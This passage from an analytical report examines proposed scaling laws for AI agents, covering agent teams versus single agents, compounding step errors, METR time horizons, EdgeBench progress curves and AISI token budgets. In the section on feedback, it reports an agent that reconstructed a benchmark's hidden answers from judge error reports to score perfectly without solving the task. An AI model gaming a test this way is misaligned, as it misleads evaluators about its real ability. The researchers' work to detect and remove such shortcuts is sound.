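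|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6 | 18.5 | 51.18 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 26.8 | 52.37 |
| 10 | 38.8 | 37.1 | 53.05 |

Going from three rounds to five added 1.19 points, and going from five to ten added 0.68. A log-linear trend through the scores at three and five rounds already assumes diminishing returns, but it predicts 54.0 at ten rounds, which is higher than the actual score. The reason may be that new sources became harder to find. Each extra round brought in almost six new sources up to round five, but only about one after that. The score rose by roughly a tenth of a point per added source in both steps, so the sources seem to have stayed about equally useful.

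With only ten questions and three budgets tested, that is more a hypothesis than a finding. Among the parts of the score, insight kept rising, from 52.27 to 53.43 to 54.70. Comprehensiveness made most of its gain by the fifth round, and readability hardly changed. A user who mainly wanted an original analysis might reasonably run ten rounds, while someone who wanted a thorough overview could stop at five.

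### One agent on the team's budget

Anthropic expects teams of agents to offer a benefit beyond using more tokens. In its job listing *research engineer agents*, it says that training Claude to work within large groups "represents a new axis for scaling test time compute," or compute spent on running a model. Groups would be a separate axis in any strong sense only if a team beat a single agent that used the same amount of compute.

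It usually doesn't on reasoning problems without web search, according to the Stanford comparison mentioned earlier. The most careful 2026 comparisons of agents with tools are in programming, where work is generally harder to divide than in research.

Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had agents build entire programs from written specifications and compared a single agent with a main agent that could delegate to parallel subagents, at equal time and at equal cost. On randomly drawn tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, for up to 3.8 times the cost. They helped more on hard tasks. For some tasks, agents had a working copy of the program they were asked to build. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, adding one sentence instructing the single agent to try out this copy first recovered most of the subagents'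 advantage at much lower cost.

Much of the apparent benefit of teamwork came from checking, which teams did more of than single agents. With the later GPT-6.1 Sol, single agents checked more of their own work without being told to, and the advantage of subagents shrank. A curve for team size measured on the older model would have overestimated how much the newer one gains from adding agents.

Vals AI, an independent testing company, obtained similar numbers in October 2026. As KIberblick's *Agenten-Teams* (2026) reports, it had a single agent build 50 web applications and then had a lead agent with up to five subagents build them. Vals tested two models at two settings for reasoning effort:

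| Model and effort | Tests passed, single agent | Tests passed, team | Team's cost (single agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | 5.1 |

Vals ran each configuration just once, and only the gain in the first row is larger than chance could easily explain. Even in that case, raising the effort of a single GPT-6 Sol agent from medium to maximum helped more than giving it subagents, adding 11 points instead of 7. The table doesn't show what the extra effort cost, so this is not quite an equal-cost comparison, but a buyer should want to see it before paying for a team.

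In October 2026, Anthropic itself began advising many customers to use fewer subagents. *Building agents* (2026) discusses companies whose systems had come to resemble an organization chart, with a subagent for each department or type of problem. In comparisons across several of these deployments, a single agent that loads instructions and tools only when it needs them frequently did better work than the team of subagents, often at lower cost and with less delay. Where the single agent does better work for less money, it is the better choice even without a comparison at equal budgets. Anthropic charges by the token, so it has little financial reason to exaggerate the case for using fewer tokens.

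This advice is still based on selected customers whom Anthropic does not name. Their agents mostly answered questions about products or routed requests, which is very different from open-ended research. The post recommends keeping subagents when a single agent measurably gets worse as its context fills up, when several tasks can run in parallel in fresh contexts, or when one agent has trouble choosing among its tools. It lists Anthropic's own research system among the good uses. *Building agents* and the 2025 post are consistent because finding the board members of dozens of companies can be done in parallel, while processing a customer's return usually can't.

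Merging agents can improve quality partly because every handoff is a summary, and summaries lose details. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), an account of Anthropic's advice against the uncontrolled growth of subagents, lists this loss among the typical problems of large organizations' agents, along with departments that each test their own subagent while nobody tests the whole system. In web research, summarizing often makes a team useful, because the lead agent needs only the answer from each page. It becomes harmful when a detail omitted from one subagent's findings would have changed what another should look for.

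### Fresh context and speed

Defenders of teams can argue that an equal-token comparison ignores two advantages of subagents. Several subagents can finish sooner than one agent, and each starts with an empty context window, so hours of earlier searching can't interfere with its work. A single agent can also work from a fresh context window, so only the first advantage is specific to teams.

*MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) describes a research agent that works on a question in episodes. If an episode doesn't lead to an answer, the next one starts with only the original question. Restarting removes any accumulated misleading material, although the agent may also have to repeat useful searches. Zhang tested restarts directly in long programming runs. In every comparison, a single agent that periodically began a new session made faster early progress than one that continued its old conversation.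 Each restart cleared the conversation but kept the program the agent was writing. Along with Kimi's BrowseComp scores, these findings suggest that fresh context is worth the extra work, and that either a team or a single agent that restarts can provide it.

Speed is harder for a single agent to match than other advantages of multiple agents, but the published figures overstate how much of the speedup comes from the number of agents. In the passages Willison quotes, Anthropic says it cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries by having the lead agent start three to five subagents at the same time instead of one after another, and having each subagent use three or more tools at once. Running five subagents in parallel can save at most 80% of the time they would take in sequence. To reach 90%, the parallel tool calls must have at least halved the remaining time, and a single agent can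 also open several web pages at once.

Extra agents can slow a system down, since the lead agent has to write instructions, wait for the slowest subagent and read the results. One of Anthropic's customers found that a single agent was about twice as fast as its previous team of agents, according to KIberblick. A team will still usually finish sooner when the research divides into independent parts. A scaling law for that advantage would have to predict elapsed time, with a separate term for work that has to wait for earlier results.

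## Long chains of dependent steps

When each step needs the result of the one before, extra agents can do little in parallel, and how far a run gets depends on the error rate per step. An agent can make more progress in a longer run, but it is also more likely to make a mistake that ruins every later step.

### How errors compound

If every step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure sinks the task, the chance of completing n steps is p^n. The number of steps at which success falls to a rate s is then

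n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success rate per step (p) | Steps at which success falls to 80% | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 22 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 223 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 2,231 | 6,931 |

When p is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the 50% length. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% would barely show on a single-step test, but it raises the 50% length from 69 steps to 138. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short benchmarks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

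A team of agents could, in principle, achieve the same kind of improvement. If three agents each carried out every step at p = 0.99 and went with the majority, and their errors were independent, the 50% length would rise from 69 steps to about 2,300. But Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only marginally increased the length of tasks models could complete, which would make sense if copies of a model tend to make errors on the same steps.

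### Execution without planning

A model may fail a long task because it has a bad plan, lacks some knowledge, or makes a mistake in carrying out the plan. Sinha and colleagues isolated mistakes in carrying out the plan by supplying both the plan and the knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99, and had it keep a running total, a task that doesn't get harder as it goes on. If *crane* is 41 and *plant* is −17, a model that receives those two words in turn should answer 41 and then 24.

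Sinha and colleagues first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word, but even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models went considerably longer without a mistake than small ones, but the researchers did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes from any one family.

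Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, so a constant p does not describe these models. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Length had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters. But in both large and small models, accuracy dropped further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to produce likely continuations of a text, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. They also found signs of self-conditioning in agents on more realistic benchmarks, including web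 shopping.

Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking models at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in one go. The researchers raised the number of words in a single request and looked for the largest at which a model still gave the right total at least 80% of the time. The last column below converts the result to an error rate, assuming that the rate was constant:

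| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These models are now more than a year old. Numbers can be added in any order, so a model could in theory work on parts of the sum in parallel, which makes the task easier than one whose steps must be done in sequence.

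More recent work suggests that step accuracy still depends on task length in reasoning models. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models from different families two versions of the same task, one with twice as many steps, and compared accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the shared steps in the longer version. The largest part of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists in the prompt, which for one of the models added only 144 tokens. Self-conditioning alone can't explain the drop, because the shared steps come at the beginning of both versions.

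### METR's time horizon

Real tasks rarely divide into steps that can be counted, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long skilled people need to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of the tasks, measured this way, that the model completes 50% of the time.

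METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It uses expert estimates or times from quality-assurance tests where it has no reliable timings. It then runs each model six times per task and fits a logistic curve to the results, with human time on a logarithmic scale:

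chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

A time horizon measures tasks by the hours they take humans. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. METR also excludes work that anyone could split into independent pieces, so it would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its long tasks are therefore ones that a team can't shorten simply by dividing them up, such as debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new fault.

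Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024, and estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's later estimate that the horizon doubled every 129 days after 2023 (95% interval 104 to 158 days). METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the update puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

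Forecasts from the trend have been mediocre. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that in January, extending the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours for the best model at the end of 2026. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24 hours. If a work week is 40 hours, the old trend was too low by at least half before the year ended, although METR had also added longer tasks by then. Growth has stayed roughly exponential, but the exponent has changed, which is a serious problem for a formula meant for extrapolation.

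The horizon estimates for individual models are much less certain than the direction of the trend. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because the model solved nearly every task in the test suite. METR warned that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks. Small decisions in the analysis also affect the estimates. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

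ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human timings, which METR's method treats as exact, affect the results. Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the normal difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This supports the trend, but the doubling time could also be wrong if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which the check did not test.

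According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had been scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. Human completion time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks get much longer for people but hardly any harder for models.

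Ordinary work may be much harder than METR's test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizon estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from the models' scores on a general capability index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. But METR also says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work.

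METR's trend across model releases does not show how performance changes when a fixed model makes more tool calls, which is its main limitation as evidence for a scaling law in tool calls. Each point is a different model, usually better trained and often run in a different harness. As with MiroThinker, measuring the effect of tool calls would require running one model under several limits on them.

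### The half-life hypothesis

A fixed model does have a success curve, which falls as tasks get longer, and Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for it. Suppose that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Then

chance of success = 2^(−t / h)

This is the p^n rule with task length measured in human minutes instead of steps, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

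Ord's curve has one constant where METR's has two, and by eye it fits the data about as well. The table compares them for an agent with a one-hour horizon, with β set to 1 in METR's formula:

| Human time for the task | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 11% |

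The curves are close up to about an hour and then separate quickly, so the choice between them matters most for very long runs. It also affects estimates of reliability. With a constant failure rate, the length of task an agent completes 99% of the time is about a seventieth of its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would complete 99% of tasks only if they took about 35 minutes or less.

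By the same reasoning, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that by March 2026, METR's figures for that model on the original suite were about 20 and 55 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. The ratio has moved from below the prediction to above it, so this comparison is weak evidence either way.

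Even in 2025, human results did not fit the hypothesis of a constant failure rate. People succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which at a constant rate implies 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better than agents at repairing earlier mistakes. A constant rate would also suggest that agents are bad at recovering, since a task would then be a long series of parts, and failing any one of them would fail the whole task.

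### Uneven difficulty

Ord has since abandoned the hypothesis. Zhao quotes Ord's 2026 conclusion that agents' hazard rates (the chance of failing in the next moment, given success so far) "systematically decline as the task goes on." If so, an agent that gets through the first hour of a long run would be less likely to fail in the second. But the success curve is not enough to establish that hazard rates decline this way.

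The difficulty is the same averaging effect that turned exponential curves into power laws for repeated attempts. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 160 minutes, with a constant failure rate within each task. Over the whole set, 27% of runs fail on 10-minute tasks. Success is 36% on 80-minute tasks and 25% on 160-minute tasks, so the apparent chance of failing during the extra 80 minutes is only 30%. The failure rate seems to drop sharply only because almost all the successes on long tasks come from tasks with the 160-minute half-life. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

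Agents' success rates vary widely, even among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's 50% therefore reflects a mix of easier and harder tasks more than an even chance of success on each one.

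Zhao shows how repeated runs could distinguish between the two explanations. With a constant failure rate, four runs of a one-hour task face as many chances to fail as one run of a four-hour task, so the horizon for four successes in a row should be a quarter of the horizon for one success. In METR's data it is shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4, according to an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites. In Zhao's model, this means differences between tasks account for more than all of the apparent decline in the failure rate, and the rate within a task rises.

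That conclusion needs two assumptions. The mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, and the first hour of a ten-hour task must be no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao's own experiments are evidence against the second assumption, at least on an artificial task. If long tasks are harder from the start, a horizon curve can fall steeply even if no agent becomes more error-prone as it works. We therefore have good reason to doubt that the failure rate is constant, but we don't know whether it rises or falls as an agent works. Running the same tasks at two lengths and scoring both at a common checkpoint would help settle this, but METR's data show only whether each run succeeded at the end.

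### Recovery, checkpoints and cost

The p^n rule also assumes that nobody repairs a mistake. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons partly to models' greater ability to adapt to mistakes, and METR's scoring counts a run that goes wrong and recovers as a success. How much recovery is worth depends heavily on the quality of the checking. Take an agent with p = 0.99 and vary what happens after each step:

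| After each step | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| No check | 69 |
| A check finds every error, and the agent retries once | 6,931 |
| A check finds 90% of errors, and the agent retries once | 636 |
| The agent reconsiders, repairing half its errors but spoiling 1% of its correct results | 46 |

The retries in this example succeed 99% of the time, which is optimistic if the agent tends to repeat its mistakes. The last row is less contrived than it may look, since *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that prompting models to reconsider can spoil correct answers, and that whether self-correction helps depends on where the feedback comes from and how the model was trained. A failing test gives the model new information, which a request to think again may not. Sinha and colleagues found that asking models to verify their own answers did not fully eliminate self-conditioning, but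 that deleting the earlier history from the context reduced it.

Checkpoints have an even larger effect on the number of steps needed. If the agent finds an error only at the end and then starts over, the expected number of steps per success is n / p^n. At p = 0.99, a 100-step task takes 273 steps on average and a 500-step task takes about 76,000. With a perfect check after every step and unlimited retries, the 500-step task takes an average of 505 steps, plus the checks themselves.

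Long runs also cost more per step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the context and the model processes the whole context every time, 100 steps involve about 5 million input tokens and 1,000 steps about 500 million, a hundredfold increase for ten times the steps. Developers can reduce this cost by reusing stored computations or clearing the context.

METR's time horizons don't account for how many tokens a model used. Each run has a token limit and a time limit, and METR checks that the model had enough tokens, but two models with the same 12-hour horizon could still have very different running costs. Measuring long tasks is also slow. The thousand or so runs in an evaluation should take about a day, but METR usually needs at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks down, tasks need repairs, and people have to review suspicious successes.

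## Progress of one agent over a long run

The closest thing so far to a scaling law for agents describes a single agent that keeps working on the same task. In July 2026, researchers at ByteDance reported that agents' average progress over many hours follows one simple curve with "remarkably high precision". This curve describes what a fixed model gains from more time, whereas METR's trend compares different models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured similar curves using tokens instead of hours.

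### ByteDance's law

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 134 tasks: 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in optimization, 19 in professional work such as finance, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 in games. One task is to rewrite the version-control program Git in another programming language. The tasks with recorded human effort took people an average of 57 hours each. Five models from 2026 each attempted every task three times, for 12 hours per run.

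An agent can test its work in its own workspace. It can also submit the work to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score or a diagnosis. The harness takes extra snapshots at fixed intervals and scores them without telling the agent. The agent's score at any moment is its best so far, on a scale from 0 to 100, so it can never fall. Zhu and colleagues averaged these scores over all the tasks and fitted

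S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time elapsed in hours, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time when the score reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how sharply the score rises. The researchers call the curve a log-sigmoid because it is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale.

| Model | Score at 2 hours | At 6 hours | At 12 hours | Fitted ceiling | Hours to half the ceiling | β |
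|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 55 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 60 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 52 | 1.2 | 0.49 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 63 | 4.8 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 34 | 0.9 | 0.93 |

The fits have an average R² of 0.998. The same formula fit each of the six areas separately, and it also fit longer runs of 28 hours (80 tasks, four models) and 72 hours (18 tasks, two models).

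The fitted constants are less believable than the fit itself. GLM-5.1 came fourth after 12 hours but has the highest ceiling (S_max), so if the formulas held, it would overtake Claude Opus 4.8 within a few weeks. Zhu and colleagues caution that S_max applies to the period they fitted and may not be an absolute limit.

They also tested the formula as a forecast, which few studies of agents have done. They fitted it to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the rest of the 12, with a root mean square error below one point for every model. But the held-out data were later hours of the same runs, not new runs or tasks, and the forecast extended the time less than twofold. The models also improved little in that period, gaining only 2.0 to 4.5 points between 6 and 12 hours. A log-linear trend through only the scores at 4 and 6 hours also predicts the scores at 8, 10 and 12 hours with an error below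 one point for every model. Forecasting the 72-hour runs from their first 12 hours would have been a much harder test, but for those runs the researchers report only how well the formula fits the whole curve.

### Why so many curves fit

A best-so-far score starts near zero, never falls and can't exceed 100. On a logarithmic time axis, the average of many such scores will usually be low at first, then rise, then level off. An S-shape is therefore almost guaranteed if the runs are long enough, and a high R² mostly reflects the smoothness of the average.

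Zhu and colleagues compared the log-sigmoid with three other S-shaped formulas. Its typical error was 0.390 points, and the others' were between 0.398 and 0.404. The log-linear trend's error was larger, at 0.72 points, but it had two fitted constants instead of three, and that error would still correspond to an R² of about 0.99. The researchers acknowledge that the data can't single out the log-sigmoid and say they prefer it because of their theory of how agents learn.

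For anyone planning a longer run, the choice matters a great deal. The table shows three curves that match GLM-5.1's published scores at 2 and 12 hours. In between, none of them is off by more than half a point at any published score:

| Hours | GLM-5.1's actual score | Log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 50 | Log-sigmoid with a ceiling of 100 | Log-linear trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
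| 6 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| 12 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| 120 | not measured | 45.8 | 54.2 | 52.1 |
| 1,200 | not measured | 48.8 | 70.0 | 66.7 |

With ten times as many hours, the agent gains either 8 or 17 more points, depending on the ceiling. Scores from the first two hours would help somewhat in choosing between the two log-sigmoids, which differ by about two points at half an hour. Pretraining researchers have the same difficulty when they try to predict benchmark scores instead of loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes sigmoids as hard to extrapolate and warns that realistic changes to an experiment can change the form of the curve.

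### What the average hides

Few individual runs look like the average. ByteDance Seed's own post on *EdgeBench* (2026) shows one agent improving steadily, another gaining quickly and then stalling, and a third making no progress for hours before a breakthrough. In a task to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal, GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions in 12 hours, and only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. Its largest jump, from 52.3 to 59.7, came in the fifth hour, after it had worked out which part of the analysis was lowering its score the most. The formula becomes steadily more accurate as more tasks are averaged, so it may be much more useful to someone with a hundred varied projects than to someone with one.

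An agent's average score can rise smoothly even when its progress on each task is sudden. Suppose its score on each of 100 tasks stays at zero until it has a decisive idea for that task, then jumps to full marks. If ten tasks jump between hours 1 and 2, ten between hours 2 and 4, and ten between hours 4 and 8, the average follows a log-linear trend. If jumps are rarer at very short and very long times, the average follows an S-curve. As with repeated attempts, the shape of the curve can come from the benchmark's mix of tasks.

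Zhu and colleagues propose a different explanation. They picture a task as a network of small parts, in which each solved part makes its neighbors easier to solve. Progress is slow at first because few parts are solved, and slow at the end because few remain. If x is the solved share, then

dx / d(log t) = β x (1 − x)

which gives the log-sigmoid. Time enters as a logarithm because they assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching the agent has to do.

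For a whole benchmark to follow one such curve, its tasks must reach their halfway points at about the same time and progress at similar speeds. That is doubtful because individual runs vary so much. If the halfway points are widely spread, the researchers write, the fitted midpoint and slope summarize that spread over the hours measured and are not "intrinsic benchmark constants." The fitted values would then change with a different set of tasks or a longer run, and would not carry over to a new job.

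### AISI's token budgets

AISI plots success against total tokens, which are closer to a measure of cost than hours are. Models differ in speed and price, and an outage can use up time while no work is done. GPT-5.4 had many interruptions in the second half of its EdgeBench runs, which may partly explain why its results differed from the forecast. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that success on cybersecurity exercises rose roughly log-linearly with the number of tokens, up to 50 million per attempt. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones. An attempt with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average. AISI cautioned that it had too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely.

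McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended this work to 12 models and seven benchmarks, with five runs per task in each condition. For the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they compared a typical published budget with a larger one. The last column converts the average gain to a common scale:

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Average gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
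|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 advanced problems) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

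The gains per tenfold increase differ by a factor of about 100, so no single slope describes all five. The researchers conclude that exceeding the typical budget on TerminalBench adds little, but the gain there is small mostly because the number of tokens increased only slightly. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit.

On the cybersecurity exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. In a longer test, a simulated network exercise with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stalled, apparently because it could get no further, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had leveled off after completing most of the steps. A model counts as "still improving" here if it gains at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is a low threshold.

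AISI's log-linear trend is compatible with ByteDance's log-sigmoid because the middle of a log-sigmoid is nearly log-linear. AISI may have stopped before most of its curves leveled off.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* offers a reason for the steady rise. Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task grew with the time a skilled person would take, so each increase in budget lets agents complete more of the longer tasks. AISI describes this as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, and gives examples of millions of tokens for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. That increase is larger than the exponent allows, since even with an exponent of 1, a 40-hour week would need only 40 times as many tokens as an hour.

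Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against confusing two reasons for rising token use. Models may be completing larger tasks, or they may be using more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. AISI's finding suggests that much of its own curve reflects larger tasks. The finding also means that a time horizon depends on the token budget. AISI estimates that increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises the best models' 80% horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 2 hours to 14.

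### One long run or several short ones

Both groups also compared one long run with several shorter ones. Zhu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a total of 12 hours on each of 17 tasks. One continuous run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of six separate two-hour runs, each starting from nothing, scored 36.1. Six agents could do the short runs in parallel and finish in two hours, but their best result would score about 7 points lower for the same total working time, even with a judge to pick it.

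McFadyen and colleagues found the opposite on average when they divided a fixed number of tokens among ten runs. Coverage rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. This comparison favors splitting because the harness ended a run once the model had given essentially the same answer three times in a row. Most unsuccessful runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended this way, so a single long run often left part of its token budget unused. Newer models tended to gain less from splitting on all five benchmarks.

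### Harness, feedback and the next model

Neither set of curves separates the effect of the model from that of the harness. Zhu and colleagues ran the GPT models in OpenAI's Codex and the others in Anthropic's Claude Code. They mostly gave Claude Opus 4.8 a context of a million tokens, while the other models had about a quarter of that or less. On 42 tasks, cutting Opus's context to 200,000 tokens lowered its 12-hour score by 4.4 points, more than its 2.9-point lead over GPT-5.5 on the full benchmark. In a test on 14 tasks, GPT-5.4's average rose from 26.1 to 31.8 when it set itself an explicit goal and kept working until it had checked the result. The same change added only half a point for GPT-5.5. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple harness throughout, and say that a different harness could change the results.

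The agents also got feedback far more often than most workers do. In the gravitational-wave task, GPT-5.5 submitted its work about every three minutes. Frequent scores can reveal the answers. While building EdgeBench, the researchers saw an agent make more than 400 submissions on a fluid-dynamics task, reconstruct the hidden answers from the reported errors, and get a perfect score without solving the problem. They revised or excluded the tasks where they found such shortcuts. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models resubmit added 25 points if the models learned whether each answer was right and 9 points if they did not.

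Best-so-far scoring also assumes that someone can tell which version was best. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last submission lowered success rates on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

One model's curve may not help predict the next model's. Zhu and colleagues estimate that agents' "learning speed", the points they gain in two hours on 18 selected tasks, doubles about every three months. This doubling is across successive models, and no single agent sped up in this way, although Chen (2026), in *China's ByteDance discovers new scaling law that could sustain AI boom*, reported that agents achieve it by interacting with their environments. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found a clear improvement even between two versions of Claude Mythos Preview.

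GPT-5.5, released seven weeks after GPT-5.4, passed GPT-5.4's 12-hour score in 4 hours. If GPT-5.4's fitted curve held for long enough, GPT-5.4 would need one to two weeks of continuous work to match GPT-5.5's 12-hour score.

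## Coding agents that share one codebase

A single agent's progress slows over a long run, which is a reason to add more agents to a big software project. Agents writing one program get in each other's way more than agents searching the web do, because when one changes a file, others may have to read the change, merge it with their own or repair what it broke. In early 2026, Cursor and Anthropic each had a team of agents write a program of at least 100,000 lines with little human help. Neither company ran a smaller team for comparison, so we have to borrow formulas from parallel computing to predict what extra agents would add.

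### Limits on parallel work

Suppose that only one worker at a time can do a share s of a job, and that any number of workers can divide the rest. Amdahl's law gives the speedup from N workers:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

As the number of agents N grows, the speedup approaches 1/s, where s is the fraction of the work that is serial. If 5% of the work is serial, ten agents are at best 6.9 times as fast as one, and no team can be more than 20 times as fast.

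Dependencies between steps limit how quickly a job can be finished, because it takes at least as long as its critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps. A project with 100 hours of work and a 10-hour critical path will take at least 10 hours with any number of agents. If no agent sits idle while a step is available, N agents will need at most 10 + 90/N hours, which is 14.5 hours for twenty agents.

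Neither rule allows an extra worker to do harm. But in the 1990s, as Khailo (2026) recounts in *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, engineers found that some database servers with 32 processors were much slower than servers with 8. The processors spent too much time telling each other which data had changed. The computer scientist Neil Gunther described the effect with the Universal Scalability Law:

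C(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

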